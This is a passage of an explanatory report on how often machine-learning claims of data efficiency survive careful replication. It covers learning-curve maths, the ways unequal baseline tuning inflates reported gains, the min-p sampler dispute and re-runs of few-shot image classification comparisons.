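# How often machine learning claims of data efficiency survive careful replication

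## What a claim of data efficiency says and how it is checked

Data efficiency is how well a method performs for a given amount of training data, or how little data it needs to reach a given performance. Researchers often claim that a new method is more data-efficient than a baseline, the simpler or older method they compare it with. This report is about how often the claimed gain holds when someone repeats the comparison and takes equal care over the baseline. This matters because people are paid to produce many of the labels that models learn from, and the human judgments used to align language models are among the most expensive. Most of the evidence comes from three fields that work mainly with images, where some gains vanished, some shrank and some held.

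### The learning curve and the label-saving factor

A learning curve plots a method's error on new examples against n, the number of training examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines the curve as the average error over many training sets of each size, because any single set may give an unusually high or low error.

When two such curves are plotted together, the vertical distance between them at a fixed n is the gain in accuracy, and the horizontal distance at a fixed error is the data saved. The horizontal ratio is the label-saving factor, or how many times more labelled examples the baseline needs to match the new method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a saving in data: its best recipe for training a language model on 200 million tokens (word fragments) needs 5.17 times less data than the baseline. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez,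 Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) also measures the benefit of pretraining as data saved, by working out how much data a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one.

Many papers measure both methods at only one n, so readers have to infer the horizontal distance from the vertical one. This is easy if the baseline's curve is a power law, E(n) = a·n^(−b), where b sets how steeply the error falls. Suppose the baseline's error at n is r times the new method's. The baseline reaches the error the new method has at n only at a larger size n′, where a·n′^(−b) = a·n^(−b)/r. Solving gives n′ = n·r^(1/b), so the label-saving factor is r^(1/b). The ratio r compares errors, not accuracies. For example, a rise in accuracy from 90% to 91% cuts the error from 10% to 9%, which makes r about 1.11.

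Almost everything then hangs on b, and b has to be measured. Theory usually predicts 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger slices of data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Here is what the same advantage in error is worth at different values of b (0.128 is their figure for translation):

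| Baseline error ÷ method error | b = 0.5 | b = 0.35 | b = 0.128 | b = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.1× | 1.15× | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| 1.10 | 1.2× | 1.3× | 2.1× | 3.9× |
| 1.25 | 1.6× | 1.9× | 5.7× | 24× |

Where the curve is as flat as in the right-hand column, poor tuning that leaves the baseline's error 5% too high makes the new method look twice as data-efficient as it is.

Real curves also tend to level off above zero. Viering and Loog report that studies of curve shapes often favour a power law with an offset, a·n^(−b) + c, where c is the error that no amount of data removes. The ratio r must then compare only the parts above c. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses the baseline curve 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89 for a language model's loss (its prediction error) after training on an amount D of text. At D = 1 the baseline's loss is 3.19. If a new method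 reaches 3.06 with the same amount of text, the total loss falls by only 4%, but the removable part falls by 10%, from 1.30 to 1.17. The baseline would need about 1.6 times as much text to match that. Calculating r from the raw losses would put the figure at only 1.2 times.

The formula needs a power law only for the baseline, but for one saving factor to hold at every n, the two curves must also have the same slope. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and optimisers lowered the curve without changing its exponent. But Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, usually with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, built a database of curves for tabular data and found that about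 14% depart significantly from the textbook shape, either because error rises somewhere as data grows or because returns fail to diminish.

A data efficiency factor is less certain when it is extrapolated from fitted curves than when it is measured. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, found that small changes in the measurements greatly change the fitted constants of a power law with offset, even when the curve fits well. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper on learning from preferences, report both kinds of factor. Their method matched with fewer than 20,000 labels what the baseline achieved with 200,000, a factor of more than 10. They also project a factor of 1,000 at a million labels by extending two fitted curves far past the data. For the factor to grow that fast, the new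 method's curve has to be about twice as steep as the baseline's. That may be right, since the method also changes which examples it asks about, but the tenfold figure is much better supported.

### How a comparison works

A careful experiment splits the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, then researchers choose settings using a labelled validation set, and they take the final score from a test set used in neither step. Asghari and colleagues, for instance, used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and another 1,000 for the reported results.

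These settings are called hyperparameters. Edward Raff's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (The Gradient, 2020) describes them as knobs that change an algorithm's behaviour but that the algorithm does not learn for itself. The usual example is the learning rate, the size of each training step. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings that researchers try for it before they report a result. Viering and Loog point out that the best settings can depend strongly on n, so a fair learning curve requires fresh tuning at every training size. This takes a lot of computation, and researchers may be tempted to tune the baseline less.

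The seed is the number that starts the random generator. It fixes the network's initial weights, the order of the examples and sometimes how the data is split, so scores vary somewhat by chance from one seed to another. Yan and colleagues used five seeds to set aside test data and, within each of those splits, five more to set aside validation data. This lets them distinguish a real bump in a curve from noise.

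A stronger backbone, the neural network that turns an input into features, can raise the score of almost any method built on it. An equal-tuning comparison gives every method, including the baseline, the same model, data and tuning budget.

### Three fields that supply most of the evidence

Few-shot classification is the task of recognising new classes from one or five labelled examples of each. Researchers first train a network on a large labelled collection of other classes. They then test it on many small tasks, typically with five new classes each, and average the accuracy. Much of the field's work went into meta-learning, which trains the network on many simulated tasks so that it adapts quickly to a real one. The simple baseline trains an ordinary classifier on the old classes and fits a new final layer to the few new examples. Claims in this field are directly about data, because the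 number of new labels is fixed at a few per class and a better method has to reach higher accuracy with them.

In semi-supervised learning, the model gets a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The standard experiment takes a fully labelled dataset such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and hides all but a few thousand or a few hundred of the labels. Some methods train the network to give the same answer for two distorted copies of one picture, and others train it on its own confident guesses as if they were labels. The natural baseline is a model trained on the labelled examples alone. *ACT as Human* (2025) puts the cost of a human label for CIFAR-10 at 8 cents, or $4,000 for the full set, so a method that needed only 4,000 labels would save $3,680. The cost of validation labels is easy to forget but should be counted too.

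Metric learning trains a network to place inputs so that distance reflects similarity. Two photographs of one bird species should land close together, and photographs of different species far apart. The test uses classes absent from training, and a common score is how often an image's nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. Metric-learning papers mostly claimed higher accuracy from a fixed training set, not a saving in labels. Converting their results to a label saving requires the factor r^(1/b), and without a measured b the size of any saving is a guess. If the accuracy gain disappears, however, r equals 1 and the label-saving factor is 1 for any b.

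### Labels in alignment training

A language model first learns to predict text, and alignment training then shapes how it answers people. The simplest form of alignment training is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example answers. The next step usually relies on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for which is better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses such pairs for training. First, people compare answers. Then a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out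 the standard version, in which the reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score s(x, y), and the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)). The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of 1/2.

Comparing two long answers takes more effort than naming the animal in a photograph. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference pair costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports paying 10 to 70 cents a pair. Its annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and the work took about nine months. An ordinary human label on a social-media comment costs about 8 cents, according to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). Pairs that one language model writes and another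 labels cost Banerjee and colleagues one or two cents each.

Researchers often measure the result with a judge model, which scores or compares answers in place of a human. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. This measure is rough. When Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge against two human annotators, its choices matched each annotator's on 66% to 78% of comparisons. The annotators agreed with each other on 60% of comparisons for one task and 80% for the other.

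Learning curves for preference data may not follow a power law. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under such a law, the proportion of labels saved depends on the starting point. Increasing the improvement by 10% takes about 7 times as many labels when starting from 10,000 comparisons and about 11 times as many from 100,000. However, a large reward model rather than people supplied the labels, and none of the four growth laws they compared levels off, whereas the curve fitted by Asghari and colleagues does.

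Training on a small amount of preference data can make a model worse. In one summarisation experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, a model's win rate fell from 0.41 before training to 0.20 after training on 230 human pairs, and it needed about 6,000 pairs to return to 0.41. A label-saving factor has no clear meaning in that range.

### Reproduction and re-evaluation

Reproduction means obtaining a paper's reported number again with the same method and settings. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several grades of reproduction, according to whether the original team or another one does the work and whether it uses the original code and data. In an earlier essay, Raff argues for the hardest grade, working from the paper without the original code, partly because a bug in that code may have produced the good result.

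Re-evaluation tests whether the reported gain holds once the comparison is made fair. Researchers can reproduce a reported number exactly and still find that the gain disappears, because the problem was in the baseline it was compared with. Raff and colleagues describe such reproduction as "strictly achievable but meaningless". Their example is metric learning, where researchers had changed the optimiser or added network layers along with their proposed method, so the method got credit for the combined effect.

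A hypothetical example shows the four possible outcomes. A paper reports 70% accuracy for its method and 64% for the baseline. A second team runs the method and gets 70%, so the reproduction succeeds. The team then gives the baseline the same backbone and tuning budget as the method. The gain has survived if the baseline stays at about 64%, shrunk if it rises to 67%, and been erased if it reaches 70%. If the baseline reaches 72%, the result is reversed. These categories are approximate, since a difference of half a point may be no more than the spread between seeds, and a gain that is erased with one backbone may survive with another.

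A new method can still show a gain when it is compared with a stronger baseline. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested whether mixing general web text into the last stage of training helps a small language model learn a specialised subject from 4 million tokens. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, mixing helped as much as having 1.09 to 1.87 times the specialised data, depending on the subject. They then built a better baseline by using one continuous learning-rate schedule for all of training, and that change alone helped as much as having 2.8 to 9.9 times the data. If they had used the better schedule only with their own method, they could have reported a much larger gain, most of it due to the schedule. They used it for both, and mixing still helped as much as having 1.53 to 2.06 times the data.

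## How unequal tuning produces gains that are not there: the statistics

If researchers try many settings and report the best score, that score goes up even when every setting is equally good, because scores vary by chance. So a new method that gets more tuning than its baseline should score higher even if the new idea contributes nothing. Researchers can calculate the expected gap from how much the scores vary and how many trials each method had.

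### The best of many trials

Suppose a team trains a model k times, and each run's score is an independent draw from one distribution. Let F(v) be the probability that a single run scores at most v. The best of k runs scores at most v only if all k of them do, which has probability F(v)^k. The average best score follows from this: *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) defines it as the integral of v with respect to F(v)^k. For normally distributed scores, the best run beats the mean by c(k) standard deviations, where c depends only on k:

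| Trials, k | c(k) | Lead over the mean if the standard deviation is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 |

If two identical methods have scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a team runs one of them once but reports the best of 50 runs of the other, the second will look about 1.1 points better on average. At an error rate of about 10%, the formula r^(1/b) turns this difference into an apparent label-saving factor of 1.4 when b is 0.35 and 2.5 when b is 0.128, although the true factor is 1.

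Most of the advantage comes early. Going from 1 trial to 10 adds 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 10 to 100 adds only 0.97. In this example, a baseline with 10 trials would trail an identical method with 50 by less than 0.4 points, so comparisons are most suspect when nobody tuned the baseline at all. These figures are approximate because real scores are not exactly normally distributed. Some settings fail badly, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

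### What fresh test data can and cannot remove

Reporting the chosen setting's test score instead of its validation score removes part of the inflation. A validation score is the trained model's true quality plus an error from measuring it on a limited number of examples. Suppose quality varies between runs with standard deviation q, the measurement error has standard deviation e, and the two are independent and normal. The chosen setting's average lead on the validation set is then c(k)·√(q² + e²). A share q²/(q² + e²) of that lead is real quality, and the rest is measurement error.

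With q = 0.4 and e = 0.3, the combined standard deviation is 0.5. The best of 50 runs leads by 1.12 points on the validation set but by only 0.72 on new test examples, because the other 0.40 comes from luck with the validation examples.

The chosen model really is better than the average run by the remaining 0.72 points. But this lead is not evidence for the new method, because 50 trials would have improved the baseline just as much. Some of the lead may also come from a lucky seed. Researchers can check for this by retraining the chosen setting with new seeds, but not by using a new test set, which would measure the same trained network. To remove the part that comes from better settings, they have to tune the baseline as much as the new method.

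### Reporting performance against tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose that researchers publish a curve of the expected best validation score against the number of trials. If the team chose its settings at random, it can estimate this curve from its finished trials without extra training. Let F(v) be the share of observed scores at or below v, and G(v) the share strictly below v. The estimated expected best of n trials is the sum of v[F(v)^n − G(v)^n] over all distinct observed scores v.

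The ranking of two methods often changes with the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter settings each for logistic regression and a small neural network on a task of grading the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the network was ahead after that. They also revisited an earlier study of ELMo, a pretrained network that supplies features for words, which had concluded that keeping those features fixed is better than fine-tuning them. Dodge and colleagues agreed for budgets between about six hours and one day of computing. With ten days, fine-tuning did better, and with less than two hours, an older and simpler set of word features beat both.

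The same curves roughly show how much tuning went into a published result. For SciTail, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Dodge and colleagues estimated how many trials each of four models needed for its expected best accuracy to match its published accuracy. The simplest baseline needed 2, and the model proposed by SciTail's creators needed 20. This suggests that the creators tuned their own model more, though the estimate depends on the range of settings searched. With many trials, every model did substantially better than its published figure.

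Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee a fair comparison. Dodge and colleagues point out that years of experience may have narrowed the search for a familiar method to a good range, and that one method may need far more compute per trial than another. But if the method with the smaller budget wins, the conclusion is safe, because giving that method more trials would not change it.

### How many labels it takes to tell two methods apart

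Tuning also uses labels, because someone has to label the validation set. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its true mean. A model's measured error rate is such an average, where each example counts as 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. With n examples, the probability that the measured error rate is off by p or more is at most 2·exp(−2np²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2p²), which is about 18,400 for p = 0.01. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) make the same calculation in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* and get nearly 20,000. One of the standard tests in semi-supervised learning provides only 4,000 labels for training.

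Even 18,400 examples may not be enough to distinguish two methods that are one point apart, because the two estimates can be wrong in opposite directions. Measuring each to within half a point takes about 74,000 examples, four times as many. But Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it has to hold for every error rate. If the error rate is near 15%, a normal approximation gives about 4,900 examples to measure one method to within a point.

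Testing both methods on the same examples saves much more, because only the examples that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the measured difference. Suppose the methods have error rates of 15% and 14% and disagree in this way on 5% of examples. The variance of the measured difference is then about 0.05/n, against 0.25/n if each method had its own validation set. Measuring the difference to within a percentage point takes about 1,900 shared examples, or about 9,500 per method with separate sets.

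Someone with only 1,000 labels cannot set aside 1,900 for validation. Suppose they set aside 100 and use them to compare 50 equally good settings, each with a 15% error rate, where any two disagree on 5% of examples. By chance alone, the setting that scores best will look about 3.6 points better than the average. If the settings instead differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, choosing the apparent best improves the model by about 0.2 points on average, compared with 0.9 if measurement were perfect. Heavy tuning is mostly wasted at this scale. Oliver and colleagues found in an experiment that a validation set of about this size could not separate their methods, even on the same examples.

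Published experiments often avoid this difficulty by tuning on more labels than someone short of labels would have. Oliver and colleagues note that many papers train on 1,000 labelled images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but choose settings on the standard validation set of roughly 7,000 more. A method tuned like that has used about 8,000 labels, and a practitioner who had that many would put most of them into training.

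### Test-set selection, copied baselines and publication

A test set no longer protects against inflated scores if researchers look at it while choosing what to report. Some pick the settings with the best test score. Others save many checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different moments in training, and report the best one on the test set, a practice later found in published metric-learning papers. The reported score is then the highest of many noisy results, and no fresh data remain to correct it. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so 100 of them inflate the score by less than the 2.5 standard deviations that 100 independent runs would. If researchers do this for both methods in a comparison, the inflation partly cancels, but the method with the noisier scores still gains more.

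Copying a baseline's score from an older paper causes a different problem, because any tuning the baseline lacked then is still missing. Oliver and colleagues give an example from two semi-supervised learning papers that used what was supposed to be the same baseline on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The baseline's error was 34.85% in one paper and 20.66% in the other, but the papers' own methods had almost the same error, at 12.36% and 12.31%. The gain was therefore about 22 percentage points in the first paper and 8 in the second. An author who copied the weaker baseline could report a large gain for a mediocre method.

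Selection by journals and conferences can inflate gains even if every team works carefully. Imagine 100 teams, each testing a different worthless method with equal tuning, where the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If only gains above one point are published, about 8 of the 100 teams will publish, and they will report an average gain of 1.3 points. If each method instead has a true gain of half a point, about 24 will publish, with an average reported gain of 1.4 points, nearly three times the true gain. A good re-evaluation would erase the gains in the first case and shrink them in the second, so a gain that shrinks on re-evaluation is not by itself evidence of careless work.

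### The min-p case

A dispute about how language models choose words shows several of these mechanisms together. It concerns text quality rather than data efficiency, but the statistics are the same. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even, which gives more varied text with more mistakes. The widely used top-p sampler picks from only the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability of p.

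In *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed min-p, which discards any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 80%, only tokens with at least 8% remain. They reported that min-p improved quality and diversity. Reviewers for ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper the 18th highest score of all submissions.

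Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, recounts that a labmate spent three months trying to improve on min-p and found that, without control over tuning, almost any sampler could be made to look like the best. A large experiment followed this anecdote. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, tested four samplers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used nine language models, each before and after its training to follow instructions, with 31 temperatures and six values of each sampler's own setting, if it had one. They then drew equal numbers of settings for each sampler, from 1 to 100, and averaged the best score over 150 repeats, which again gives an expected-maximum curve.

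With equal budgets, min-p's advantage almost vanished. In a blog post on the work, also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of 18 models and that top-p did better for the other 3. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts were in a format meant only for Llama models. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

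The original comparison was unequal. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in the tests with a judge model, min-p was tried with about twice as many settings as top-p and about ten times as many as plain sampling, which uses temperature alone. Min-p and top-p each had two scores at the same temperature, and the original paper reported the higher one for min-p (a win rate of 52.01%, not 50.14%) and the lower one for top-p (50.07%, not 50.43%). The revised paper gives 50.43% for top-p. The remaining difference of 1.6 points is well within each score's margin of error of 3.7 points either way.

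A poor baseline setting also affected the human ratings. In one condition, Nguyen and colleagues ran top-p with p = 0.1, which leaves very few tokens to choose from. At the lowest temperature, raters gave it 2.40 out of 10 for diversity, against 5.83 for min-p. With p = 0.9, top-p scored 7.04, and min-p in the matching condition scored 7.74. The original analysis pooled all the conditions into one test. Schaeffer and colleagues left out the p = 0.1 condition and made 12 separate comparisons with top-p and plain sampling. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

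Nguyen and colleagues have withdrawn some inflated figures about how many software projects use min-p, but their revised paper keeps the main claims. They defend comparing samplers at a fixed temperature by saying that users often choose the temperature first, and they say they took their settings from common recommendations and earlier research. Min-p's advantage at high temperatures is too large to be noise. With Mistral 7B at a temperature of 1.5, min-p solved 18.4% of the GSM8K problems and top-p solved 0.7%. But at a temperature of 0.7, both solved more than 35%, so somebody who only wants correct answers has no reason to use the higher temperature.

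Min-p therefore lost its claimed advantage in peak accuracy on most models but kept its advantage at high temperatures. The evidence on diversity is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues tested 20 configurations each of min-p and top-p on Mistral 7B and found that min-p combined accuracy and automatically measured diversity better. But in their second study with human raters, Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

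Schaeffer's 2026 essay describes a similar pattern for p-less, a newer sampler with no setting to tune. The p-less paper's main results compare it with competitors at their default settings. In a wider search on one model, top-p reached 0.264 on the paper's summary measure of accuracy across temperatures, compared with 0.267 for p-less. Schaeffer also reports that conferences have rejected the min-p critique several times. This is one side's account, but if negative results are harder to publish than positive ones, the selection described above is stronger.

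### When unlabelled data can really save labels

These calculations do not rule out real gains in data efficiency, and a separate theory describes when semi-supervised learning can achieve them. Unlabelled examples show how the inputs are distributed, which reduces the need for labels only if that distribution is informative about the labels. If photographs of ten kinds of animal formed ten separate clusters, a learner could find the clusters without labels and then ask for one label in each. If each cluster contained a mix of animals, finding the clusters would not help, and a method that relied on them could do worse than one that ignored the unlabelled data. Oliver and colleagues saw such harm in an experiment where the unlabelled pictures came from different classes from the labelled ones.

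Ben-David, Lu and Pál proved a version of this limit in 2008 for simple classifiers that divide a line into intervals, with inputs spread smoothly along the line and no assumption about how labels relate to inputs. In this setting, even perfect knowledge of the input distribution reduces the number of labels a learner needs only by a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that a similar limit holds much more widely. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi showed in 2013 that the reduction can be arbitrarily large for sufficiently rich families of classifiers, so the limit is not universal. Neither result predicts how many fewer labels a particular neural network will need on photographs, where clusters often correspond to labels.

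No one can calculate from theory how much unequal tuning inflated the published gains, because that depends on the number of trials and the spread of scores for each method, and papers rarely reported either. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 10% gave the number of trials and 10% gave the distribution of scores. For papers that omit this information, the only way to measure the inflation is to run the comparison again.

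## Controlled re-runs of few-shot image classification

Several teams have re-run the comparison between meta-learning and a simple baseline in few-shot classification. Training the baseline properly removed nearly all of meta-learning's reported lead on a standard benchmark of everyday objects. Meta-learning still led on a benchmark of bird species, where the baseline would need nearly twice as many labels to match it.

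### Meta-learning and the plain alternative

In meta-learning, a network trains on tens of thousands of simulated tasks. Each task uses five classes drawn at random from the base classes, the large labelled collection available beforehand, and provides one or five labelled images of each class. The network has to classify other images of those five classes using only these examples, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors.

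The methods differ in how they use the examples. Matching Networks compare the features of a new image with those of every labelled example. Prototypical Networks average the features of each class's examples into one point, the prototype, and choose the class whose prototype is nearest to the new image's features. Relation Networks learn how to compare images instead of using a fixed distance. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) learns starting weights from which a few training steps on the examples produce a good classifier.

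Researchers train the plain baseline on all the base classes at once rather than on simulated tasks, then freeze its backbone and fit a new final layer.

### Four meta-learning methods on common ground

*A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification* (Chen et al., 2019) ran these four methods and the baseline with the same backbones and optimiser on two datasets, mini-ImageNet and CUB. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of 600 images each, with 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, split 100, 50 and 50 in the same order. Each score is an average over 600 test tasks, each with five classes and 16 test images per class.

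Ravi and Larochelle reported in 2017 that the baseline reached 51.0% accuracy on mini-ImageNet with five examples per class (5-shot). Chen and colleagues' version reached 54.5% under similar conditions, and 62.5% when they trained it on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images (data augmentation). The meta-learning methods scored between 62.7% and 66.6%.

"A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification" also tested a baseline with a cosine classifier as its final layer. An ordinary final layer scores class k by the product f(x)·w_k, where f(x) is the image's feature vector and w_k is the class's weight vector. The cosine version divides this product by the lengths of both vectors, so the score depends only on the angle between them, and training pulls the feature vectors of a class towards one direction. This baseline reached 66.4% accuracy, against 66.6% for Relation Networks,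 the best of the four few-shot methods compared. The two are effectively tied, since each score has a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

The change is larger when measured in labelled examples. The baseline's old scores with one and five examples imply a learning curve with an exponent b of about 0.12. By the formula r^(1/b), the baseline would need about 20 times as many labelled examples to match the published 65.3% for Relation Networks. With the re-run scores, the factor is about 1.5 for the augmented baseline and 1.0 for the cosine baseline. A curve through two points gives only rough estimates, and the factor of 20 also extrapolates from five examples per class to a hundred. But most of the apparent saving clearly came from a badly trained baseline.

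Chen and colleagues point out that they did not invent the cosine layer. Two few-shot papers from 2018 had used similar designs. The tie therefore counts against training on simulated tasks, but not against every idea from few-shot research.

The ranking changed with the backbone and the data. These are the accuracies in four conditions, where the deeper backbone is ResNet-18, an 18-layer network:

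| Method | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot, 4 layers | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot, 18 layers | Birds, 1-shot, 18 layers | Trained on mini-ImageNet, tested on birds, 5-shot, 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.5% | 74.3% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Cosine baseline | 66.4% | 75.7% | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Matching Networks | 63.5% | 68.9% | 73.5% | 53.1% |
| Prototypical Networks | 64.2% | 73.7% | 73.0% | 62.0% |
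| MAML | 62.7% | 65.7% | 68.4% | 51.3% |
| Relation Networks | 66.6% | 69.8% | 68.6% | 57.7% |

On mini-ImageNet with the deeper backbone, both baselines beat all four meta-learning methods. When the base classes came from mini-ImageNet and the test classes were birds, the plain baseline won by at least 3.5 points. But when both sets of classes came from the bird dataset, Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks were 6 to 8 points ahead with one example per class. Summaries that describe the paper as a defeat for meta-learning tend to omit this result. To match Prototypical Networks on the bird dataset, the plain baseline would need about 1.8 times as many labels and the cosine baseline about 1.6 times as many. These factors are almost the same with five examples per class.

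### How sound the re-run is

Chen and colleagues checked their code by comparing its scores with the published ones. The largest shortfall was for Prototypical Networks, which scored 44.4% with one example per class, against 49.4% in the original paper. The main cause was that Chen and colleagues trained every method on tasks with five classes, whereas the original paper used harder tasks, with 30 classes for 1-shot and 20 for 5-shot. With the original task sizes, their version reached 47.7%, which leaves 1.7 points unexplained.

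With its own recipe, Prototypical Networks reached 66.7% at 5-shot in the re-run, level with the cosine baseline's 66.4%. If the published figures are right and the re-run's code was slightly worse, the method leads that baseline by 1.2 points at 1-shot and 1.8 points at 5-shot. Either way, its gain over the cosine baseline on mini-ImageNet with a small backbone is between zero and two points, compared with 17 points over the old 5-shot baseline.

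The result on unfamiliar birds is less reliable because the baseline adapted more than the other methods. It trained a new layer for 100 steps on the bird examples, while MAML took only a few steps and Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks did no training on them. Chen and colleagues then gave MAML 100 steps and fitted a new final layer to the frozen features of Matching Networks. Both improved substantially, especially on the unfamiliar birds. Doing the same with Prototypical Networks could reduce accuracy when the new classes resembled the old ones. The meta-learning methods may therefore have learned adequate features but performed worse because of how they used the new examples.

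The meta-learning methods also beat the two baselines in a test with handwritten characters. After training on characters from many non-Latin alphabets, they recognised English letters and digits from one example with 70% to 76% accuracy, against 64% to 65% for the baselines. With five examples, the gap nearly closed. Chen and colleagues attributed the baselines' weaker results to the lack of data augmentation in this experiment.

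Chen and colleagues did not fully equalise tuning across the methods they compared. They used the same optimiser and initial learning rate for every method, which may suit some methods better than others. They gave the meta-learning methods one advantage by using the validation set to choose when to stop training them, while training the baselines for a fixed time.

### Stronger baselines and where their gains came from

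In *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the whole pretrained network on the new examples. With one example per class, this reached 57.7% accuracy on mini-ImageNet, well behind the 62.6% of MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learning method that fits a linear classifier to each task. With five examples per class, it reached 78.2%, nearly level with MetaOptNet's 78.6%.

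They then made the fine-tuning transductive, meaning that the model also learns from the unlabelled test images before classifying them. The training objective adds the average entropy of the model's predictions on those images, −Σ p log p over the classes, to the usual error on the labelled examples. Entropy is low when a prediction is confident, so the added term favours class boundaries that leave few test images in doubt. This raised the 1-shot score from 57.7% to 65.7% but the 5-shot score only from 78.2% to 78.4%.

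The baseline's 1-shot win over MetaOptNet on mini-ImageNet depended on unlabelled test images, which MetaOptNet did not use. The win therefore does not show that ordinary fine-tuning had been as good all along. Many applications supply unlabelled images in batches, however, and Dhillon and colleagues found that even one test image per class helped. The baseline also had a larger backbone than most of its competitors and took about 21 seconds per task, roughly 300 times as long as Prototypical Networks. In the baseline's favour, Dhillon and colleagues used the same settings for all four of their standard datasets, and they estimated that tuning for each one separately would have added one or two points.

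They also noted how much accuracy varies between tasks. Their margin of error of 0.68 points over 1,000 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 11 points across 1-shot tasks. Their suggestion that this variation may make progress in the field illusory goes too far, since averages over 1,000 tasks can establish a difference of two points. But someone with a single task to solve has little assurance that the method with the better average will do better on it.

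In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on all the base classes, froze its backbone, and fitted logistic regression to the new examples without using the test images. With the same backbone as MetaOptNet, this method roughly matched MetaOptNet on mini-ImageNet, scoring 62.0% at 1-shot and 79.6% at 5-shot, compared with 62.6% and 78.6%. On tiered-ImageNet, which has more classes and separates training and test classes more strictly, it scored 3.7 points higher than MetaOptNet at 1-shot.

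The paper's subtitle raises the question of whether a good embedding, meaning good features, is all you need, and its experiments suggest that the final classifier matters too. With identical features, 1-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet was 56.3% with a nearest-neighbour rule and 58.7% with logistic regression. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length raised the latter to 61.6%, and then augmenting the examples raised it to 62.0%. Without the scaling, which takes a line or two of code, the baseline would have been clearly behind MetaOptNet.

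Tian and colleagues also reported a version that scored 64.8% and 82.1% using self-distillation, in which a second network of the same design learns from the first network's predictions as well as from the labels. They copied the scores of competing methods from earlier papers and did not give those methods self-distillation. The comparison therefore favored their baseline, and the extra two to three points are weak evidence about meta-learning.

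On Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets, logistic regression on frozen features averaged 68.0% accuracy, against 60.9% for the best earlier results, and scored higher on nine of the ten. This result is harder to dismiss because the earlier average uses the highest score among seven methods and three architectures for each dataset, which gives the competing methods many more chances to win. Better pretraining could still explain part of the gap.

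### Training and adaptation tested separately

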